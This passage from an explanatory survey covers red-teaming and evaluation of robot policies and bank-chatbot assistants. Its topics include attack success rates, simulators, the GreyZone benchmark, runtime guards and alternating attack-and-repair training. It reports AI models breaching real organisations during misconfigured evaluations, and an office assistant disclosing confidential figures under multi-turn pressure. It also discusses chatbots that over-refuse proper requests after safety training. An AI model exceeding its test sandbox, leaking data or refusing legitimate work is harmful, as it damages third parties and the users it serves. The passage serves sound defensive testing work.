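Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a related effect when they tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Except at the highest temperatures, the average success rate of single attempts barely changed, but success was spread very differently across the prompts. Studies should therefore publish the success rate for each prompt and the number of attempts.

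Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and the tests measure them accurately. Comparing the success rate for one attempt with the rate for the best of five breaks the first condition, like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A judge that makes more mistakes on one system than on the other breaks the second.

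### Why a good simulator can predict the wrong accident

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies in generated video, as the Veo team did when it found that predicted success tracked real success. Eight policies acted in the video for 30 seconds at a time, starting from images in RoboArena, a collection of trials on real robot arms. GPT-4o scored the 4,186 rollouts from 0 to 5.

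The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on real robots, and a rank correlation of 0.970. Even with only eight policies, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about 0.94 to just under 1. This is strong evidence that the videos can rank policies. The whole evaluation took 100 hours on high-end graphics chips.

It is much weaker evidence about any single rollout. Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 100 real scenes, and the simulator also predicts 20 failures but picks the scenes at random. On average, the results would look like this:

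| | Fails in reality | Succeeds in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 16 |
| Succeeds in simulation | 16 | 64 |

The predicted failure rate is exactly right, but 16 of the 20 predicted failures don't happen. If the simulator got the rate right in this way for eight policies with different failure rates, the predicted and actual rates would still correlate perfectly across policies.

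Jeon and colleagues found that their videos were usually stable until the robot touched something. After contact, objects could fall apart or change shape, so the videos are least reliable when an accident would happen. Their scoring rules give 3 points to a rollout whose video breaks down on contact. That is sensible for ranking policies, but it doesn't show whether, for example, a glass would have fallen.

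GPT-4o also scored roughly one point higher than people did across about 100 rollouts, and it sometimes reported success when the scene had hardly changed. An error that raises every policy's score by one point does not change the correlation, but it could hide a failure in a single rollout.

The same limitation applies to their tests in invented settings such as a spacecraft and a mine. The policies' scores there had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena results, so the policies ranked in much the same order in the videos of both kinds of setting. But nobody ran the robots in a real spacecraft or mine to check.

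To check single predictions, a tester has to pair each simulated rollout with a real one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, do this and have people score the match:

| Score | Predicted the real outcome? | Realistic video? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 0 | No | No |

An unrealistic-looking video with the right outcome therefore scores higher than a realistic one with the wrong outcome. Ma and colleagues conclude that following the robot's actions accurately over a long rollout matters more than looking realistic. But their outcomes are task successes and failures, and collisions with people are rare, so a simulator could match nearly all of the outcomes and still miss every such collision.

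### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

An imperfect simulator can still help estimate an average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of paired real and simulated runs to correct the estimate from a large number of simulated runs.

Suppose the kitchen arm succeeds in 70% of 60 real scenes and in 80% of simulated copies of the same scenes. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the arm succeeds in 78% of another 2,000 simulated scenes, the corrected estimate is 78% − 10% = 68%. The method also gives a *confidence interval*, a range built to contain the true success rate in, say, 90% of repeated experiments, even if the simulator is poor.

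A poor simulator makes the interval wider. The correction relies on 60 differences between paired real and simulated results. If both sets of results vary equally, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the real results, where r is the correlation between the pairs. In that case, the simulator narrows the interval only if r is above 0.5.

The experiments fit this pattern. In the first, a policy trained to pick up a tomato had to handle other objects. Its scores in the paired runs had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real runs alone would have needed over 25% more trials to produce an interval that narrow. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%.

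When Badithela and colleagues removed the one starting position of π0's four that was hardest in both reality and simulation, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulation results distinguished that position from the three easier ones but didn't predict which objects would cause trouble at those three.

The guarantee also requires the paired and extra scenes to come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the pairs used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulations used objects from a digital collection. The researchers removed digital objects with no real counterpart, but if the remaining ones were easier to grasp, the estimate would be too high.

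The method is better for measuring average performance than for assessing rare accidents. By the rule of three, 60 real runs without an accident are still consistent with an accident rate of up to about 5%. Pairing those runs with simulated ones also gives no evidence that the simulator can predict an accident, because none happened. To confirm a predicted accident, the tester should recreate the scene with safe props, as researchers have done on real robot arms with altered shapes and planted hazards.

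### A fair comparison of generators

To compare two generators, a tester has to give them the same system under test, judge, feasibility rules and budget. Hours are a better unit for the budget than rollouts, because some generators take half an hour to compute a single test. The budget should also include the time needed to train the generator and check its results by hand.

This invented comparison gives each generator enough time for 500 rollouts of the kitchen arm:

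| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 200 | 60 |
| Failures that pass the four checks | 150 | 48 |
| Distinct failures | 3 | 12 |
| Most serious failure | Touches the knife | Hits the person |
| Time spent checking | 10 hours | 3 hours |

Generator A's attack success rate is more than three times generator B's, but generator B found four times as many distinct failures, including the most serious one, and left less to check.

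The count of distinct failures depends on how the tester groups them. Two knife touches are probably the same failure if the cup's position differed by one centimetre between the tests. The tester could group failures that break the same constraint at the same stage of the movement. The tester should choose the grouping rule and the severity scale before seeing the results.

Testers should measure diversity separately, for example as the average distance between test cases, and only among confirmed failures. Otherwise, a generator that produces varied tests that cause no failures would score well. Testers should also run each generator several times, since a good result from one run may be due to luck.

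The CART results showed how much a failure rate can depend on the generator. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, likewise caution that a system's measured robustness may partly reflect the behaviour of the model that proposes the attacks. The bank can check for a weak generator by planting a fault in a copy of the chatbot, such as removing the identity check. If the generator finds no violation in that copy, its clean result on the real chatbot is little evidence that the real chatbot follows its rules.

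*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to commercial and open-source red-teaming services. The benchmark has 46 scenarios in ten applications, including a banking assistant. Each scenario fixes the starting state, the security policy, the target violation and what the attacker may do. One program resets the application between runs, and another checks the application's records for the violation, regardless of what the red-teaming service reports. If a technical error stops an attack from reaching the system, the benchmark records an error rather than a pass.

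So far, Zhou and colleagues have published only two runs, both with the same service, so GreyZone can't yet rank services. In one run, a coding assistant kept a password-like key secret through all ten messages. In the other, an office assistant refused at first and would have passed a test that ended after one message, but by the fifth message it had revealed confidential figures to someone whose claim of permission it never verified.

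### Which generator to choose

The next table matches the main generators to the tester's situation. The "Cost per run" column gives the rollout cost that best suits each method.

| Generator | Input | Cost per run | What the tester needs | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written cases | Any | Any | Ordinary access | Check known incidents and rules |
| Grid or covering array | Numbers, lists of options | Low for a full grid, medium for pairs | Control over each factor | Test combinations of factors |
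| Random sampling | Numbers, logged messages | Low | Nominal distribution | Estimate the rate of common failures |
| Cross-entropy method | Numbers | Low | Graded margin | Find any failure |
| Bayesian optimisation | Up to about 20 numbers | High | Graded margin | Find any failure in few runs |
| Adaptive stress testing | Sequences of disturbances | Low | Simulator that can replay runs, probabilities of disturbances | Find the most likely failure |
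| Importance sampling | Numbers | Low | Nominal distribution, some idea of where failures lie | Estimate the rate of rare failures |
| Diffusion model | Sequences of disturbances | Low | Graded margin | Find the full range of failures |
| Edited photographs | Images | High | The policy's internal calculations | Choose conditions to try first |
| Generated video | Images | High | A policy that can act in the video | Rank policies and suggest accidents to check |
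| Prompt archive | Text | Low | Replies from the system | Find varied failures |
| Trained prompt generator | Text | Low | Replies and a scoring judge | Produce many tests |
| Investigator agent | Conversations, tool use | Medium | Isolated copy of the service | Find failures that take several steps |

A tester with one real arm and no simulator could start with hand-written cases and then use Bayesian optimisation to choose the cup's position. The bank could first fill a prompt archive and then give its weakest topics to an investigator agent.

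### Keeping the test contained

An agent that can send email or spend money can do real damage during a test. GreyZone therefore connects its email assistant to an imitation of Gmail and its trading agent to a simulated market. The attacking service can use only the operations the scenario allows, while the programs that reset and inspect the application have separate access. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these replacements may lack some of the real services' behaviour or restrictions.

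Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Containment is therefore as much a part of test design as the constraint and the judge.

### Does red teaming inform anyone?

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They acknowledged that companies may test effectively in private, but said the public descriptions were too vague to show it.

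They based this partly on six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Many had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Only three published examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and only one of those released its full set of attacks. Reports usually gave the cost of crowdworkers but not of experts. No standard specified what a report had to contain.

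Feffer and colleagues therefore drew up questions for testers to answer before and after a test. The questions beforehand include which version they will test, which safeguards are active and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, testers should say what the exercise cost, who can read the results and who is responsible for fixing the problems.

GreyZone shows that a red-teaming exercise can specify the violation, the attacker's access and the evidence required for success. Its software is public. GreyZone doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, which is a decision for whoever deploys the application.

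Other work from 2026 suggests that much of the criticism still applies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often go from a loose idea of "safety" to a table of success rates without defining what the rates measure. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that some of those rates largely reflect judge errors, so precise-looking numbers can be as falsely reassuring as vague statements.

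If the bank announces only that it has red-teamed its chatbot, customers learn almost nothing. It would be more useful for the bank to report that three fraud investigators spent five days testing the current version with the identity check switched on, held 400 conversations of up to 20 messages, and confirmed four disclosures of two kinds. Readers could then see gaps in the testing, such as the lack of conversations in Portuguese.

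## Repairing the system and testing it again

Suppose the tester has confirmed that the kitchen arm touches the knife when the light is below 300 lux. The maker can respond in four ways:

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the policy on the failing case | Takes little effort if a simulator can rerun the case | May fix only that case |
| Collect training data in similar conditions | More likely to fix neighbouring cases too | Someone has to record the demonstrations |
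| Add a runtime guard, a program that stops the arm when it detects danger | Leaves the policy unchanged, and works even if nobody knows the cause | Misses some violations and interrupts some safe runs |
| Narrow the permitted conditions | Takes effect at once | Customers lose some uses of the arm |

The maker can combine these responses, for example by ruling out dim kitchens today and retraining over the following weeks. Ruling out conditions works only if the arm or its user can recognise them. A light sensor can stop the arm from starting below 300 lux, but a camera can't reliably detect a wet handle.

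The bank can fix some failures more precisely with ordinary code than by retraining. If its chatbot looks up balances for people who haven't proved their identity, the bank can put the identity check into the lookup program. The program then returns nothing until the check has succeeded, however persuasive the customer's messages are. Retraining is more useful for failures that ordinary code can't prevent, such as careless advice.

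### Retraining on the shapes that caused failures

Goel and colleagues retrained their plug-inserting policies on the altered plugs from their search, together with the original plug. For the policy that used only position readings, they made a separate repair for each of two altered plugs. For the policy that also used 3D camera data, they made one repair with five altered plugs. The table gives success rates in simulation:

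| Repair | Altered plugs, before | Altered plugs, after | Original plug, before | Original plug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position readings, plug 1 | 25.0% | 87.8% | 96% | 87.5% |
| Position readings, plug 2 | 45.0% | 93.8% | 96% | 96.0% |
| 3D camera data, five plugs | 31.3% | 81.3% | 86% | 87.3% |

The repairs raised performance on altered plugs by 49 to 63 percentage points. The repair for plug 1 lowered performance on the original plug by 8.5 points, although the paper describes that performance as preserved.

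The repairs also worked on the real arm without further training. Success rose from 22.5% to 90% on plug 1 and from 55% to 82.5% on plug 2. On the original plug, success was 90% before the repairs, 85% after the repair for plug 1, and 95% after the repair for plug 2. With 40 attempts per plug, each change on the original plug is a difference of two attempts, which could easily be chance. A tester would need about 160 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 96% to 87.5%.

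In these real trials, the plug started from varied positions, so the policy had learned more than one fixed movement. But Goel and colleagues did not report how a policy repaired for one altered plug performed on the other, so the gains don't show whether the robot could handle a new plug shape.

### Collecting data where the robot is weak

*Predictive Red Teaming* describes a repair that targets whole conditions instead of single objects. The researchers chose the three conditions that RoboART had predicted would be worst for one policy: blue light, a blue table background and a different table height. They recorded about 100 demonstrations in each, taking about an hour per condition. They then continued training the policy on batches of 80% old data and 20% new data, so that it would keep training on what it had already learned.

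Success rose by a factor of 2 to 7 in the three chosen conditions. It also improved in ordinary conditions. Under the other light and background colours, for which the researchers had collected no new data, it rose by a factor of 2 to 5. This is better evidence than a retest in the chosen conditions alone, although red light is quite similar to blue light. The researchers did not retest the conditions with a person, a laptop, a candle or a trash can.

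The researchers compared the repaired policy with the policy before the extra training. This shows that the new data and training helped, but not that RoboART's choice of conditions mattered. To test that, they would need to train a second copy of the policy on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions.

### Learning less from lucky successes

A demonstration can succeed by luck, for example when someone swings an open bag of coffee beans and nothing spills. To find such demonstrations, Seo and colleagues took 40 successful demonstrations per task and steered a generated video of each towards failure. A demonstration kept its weight of 1 if it still succeeded in the video, and its weight dropped to 0.1 if it failed.

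They applied these weights twice, when drawing demonstrations for training and when calculating the training loss, so a risky demonstration had roughly a hundredth of the influence of a safe one. They report that the success rate of π0.5 rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 rollouts per task. The model trained with these weights also did better than one trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights, so the weighting itself contributed to the improvement.

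This repair needs no demonstrations of how to recover from a failure. But the world model was first trained on about 150 recordings per task, including failures, so the preparation took much more data than the 40 demonstrations alone.

### Stopping the arm in time

Zhang and colleagues, who developed RedVLA, built SimpleVLA-Guard, a guard for π0. At each step, the guard reads 1,024 numbers from inside the policy and calculates a risk score between 0 and 1. It stops the arm if the score, smoothed over three steps, exceeds a threshold.

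The threshold varies during the rollout because risk scores tend to rise towards the end even in safe rollouts. Zhang and colleagues divided safe rollouts into 100 intervals and set each interval's threshold at a level that 5% of them exceeded. Since a safe rollout can cross the threshold in any of the 100 intervals, the guard may stop more than 5% of safe rollouts.

They trained the guard on equal numbers of safe and unsafe rollouts. Half of the safe ones contained a hazard that the robot had avoided, so recognising a knife was not enough to predict a violation. They kept two of the ten tasks out of training and used them for a separate test:

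| | Tasks in training | Two held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Violations with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success in ordinary scenes | 4.08 points | 10 points |

The guard prevented about two thirds of violations on familiar tasks and about half on new ones. The new tasks didn't test the guard on new kinds of danger, because the training data already included every category of hazard in the study.

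Whether the guard is worth using depends on how common and how serious the hazards are. If one run in 1,000 contains a hazard like those in the tests, then over 1,000 runs the guard would prevent about 0.6 violations, and about 41 fewer tasks would be completed. That is worthwhile if the violation is a cut hand, but probably not if it is a knocked-over cup.

Stopping can also leave a danger in place. If the guard stops the arm after the arm has turned on the stove, the stove stays on. A maker who wants both a guard and a retrained policy should retrain first, because retraining changes the internal numbers that the guard reads.

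### Why the four results can't be ranked

| Study | Measure | Main result | Conditions in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Plugs inserted | 22.5% to 90% on the real arm | The same altered plug |
| *Predictive Red Teaming* | Objects grasped | 2 to 7 times the earlier success | The same conditions, plus other colours |
| Seo and colleagues | Tasks completed | 39% to 71% | The same tasks |
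| Zhang and colleagues | Violations | 90.9% to 31.4% | The same tasks, plus two others |

An arm that stops before it touches the knife lowers the violation rate, but it counts as a failure in the other three studies. The guard could therefore score very well on violation rate but poorly on the measures those studies use.

Ratios and percentage points also give different impressions of the same improvement. An increase in success rate from 5% to 35% is a sevenfold gain, yet the robot still fails in most attempts. Goel and colleagues' repair for plug 2 only doubled the success rate in simulation, but it removed almost nine in ten failures. A policy that already succeeds 65% of the time can improve by a factor of at most about 1.5.

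The studies also used different robots, tasks and starting failures. To rank the four repairs, someone would have to apply each one to a separate copy of the same policy, with the same failures and the same number of working hours, and then give every copy the same retest.

### How repaired cases flatter the result

In this invented example, the kitchen arm has four types of failure and the maker retrains it on two of them:

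| Hazard | In the repair? | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife beside the sink | Yes | 80% | 4% |
| Glass beside the drawer | Yes | 60% | 6% |
| Wet handle | No | 50% | 46% |
| Person reaching across | No | 40% | 44% |

If the maker tests only the repaired types, it will see the average violation rate fall from 70% to 5% but miss that the rate for the other two types is still 45%. The arm has also become slightly worse around people, perhaps because its new path avoids the knife by passing closer to the person.

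If the maker splits the failures at random into training and test cases, the test won't show whether the repair works on new types of failure. A guided search produces many near-copies, so a knife at one position could end up in training and a knife one centimetre away in the test. The maker should keep whole types of failure out of the repair and use them for the test.

### The retest

A full retest has four parts:

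1. Rerun the old failures.
2. Test the types of failure that the repair left out.
3. Run the test generator again on the repaired system.
4. Check ordinary performance, including refusals.

The old failures become *regression tests*, which the tester reruns after every change to check that a fault hasn't come back. The number of runs needed depends on how often the case failed before the repair. If the arm touched the knife in 60% of runs, five clean runs are fairly convincing, since an unrepaired arm would produce them only 1% of the time. If it touched the knife in 10% of runs, the tester needs 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

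The bank needs to repeat these tests even when its own code hasn't changed. Zhou points out that a language model feature can behave differently after the provider releases a new model, someone edits the prompt template, or the documents it searches change. In regulated fields, a large enough change may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

If there are only four types of failure, leaving out two wastes much of the data. The maker can instead make four trial repairs, each leaving out a different type, and test each repair on the type it left out. If the results are good, the final repair can use all four types. The maker shouldn't keep adjusting the method until the held-out results look good, because the held-out failures would then influence the repair too.

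The new search is necessary because the old test cases targeted the old policy. It should have the same budget as the original search and new random starting points. If the maker added a guard, the search should treat the policy and the guard as one system, since some dangerous movements may keep the risk score low. A second type of generator is also useful because a repair may work mainly against the tests the first one tends to produce.

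The check on the chatbot's ordinary performance should include the paired prompts described earlier. The bank should also check that the repaired chatbot still quotes fees correctly and completes permitted card replacements.

### Alternating attack and training

The developer of a language model can search for failures and repair them in repeated rounds. A generator searches for prompts that make the chatbot break a rule. The developer trains the chatbot to answer those prompts safely, then trains the generator against the new version. AdvGRPO, mentioned earlier, is a related method.

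Alternation addresses a weakness of single repairs. A chatbot trained on a fixed list of prompts may learn little beyond that list, while a generator trained against an old chatbot keeps using weaknesses that no longer exist. In these invented results, the first three rows give the share of prompts that cause a violation:

| Test | Original chatbot | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
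| Prompts from the first search | 40% | 3% | 2% |
| New search against the current version | 40% | 24% | 17% |
| Prompts from a generator never used in training | 30% | 25% | 21% |
| Proper requests refused | 3% | 5% | 11% |

The first round almost solved the problem when measured with the prompts from the first search, but progress was much slower when measured with the new searches and the separate generator. The second round also more than doubled the share of proper requests that the chatbot refused.

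The developer can decide when to stop by giving refusals a weight μ and choosing the version with the lowest value of

violation rate in a new search + μ × share of proper requests refused

With μ = 1, the original chatbot scores 43, the version after round 1 scores 29, and the version after round 2 scores 28, so the second round is barely worthwhile. With μ = 2, the scores are 46, 34 and 39, so the developer should keep the version from round 1.

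If the generator keeps writing the same question from round to round, the chatbot learns to handle only that question, so the generator needs a reward or an archive that keeps its questions varied. The chatbot may also forget earlier repairs unless each round includes some older prompts. If the training data contains no legitimate requests, the chatbot can reach a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

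A shared judge is harder to correct for. Suppose the judge never flags replies that confirm a named person is a customer. The generator then gets no reward for finding such replies, and the chatbot gets no penalty for giving them. Every round could end with a measured violation rate near zero while the disclosures continue. The bank should therefore have fraud investigators write new prompts for the final test and read the replies themselves.
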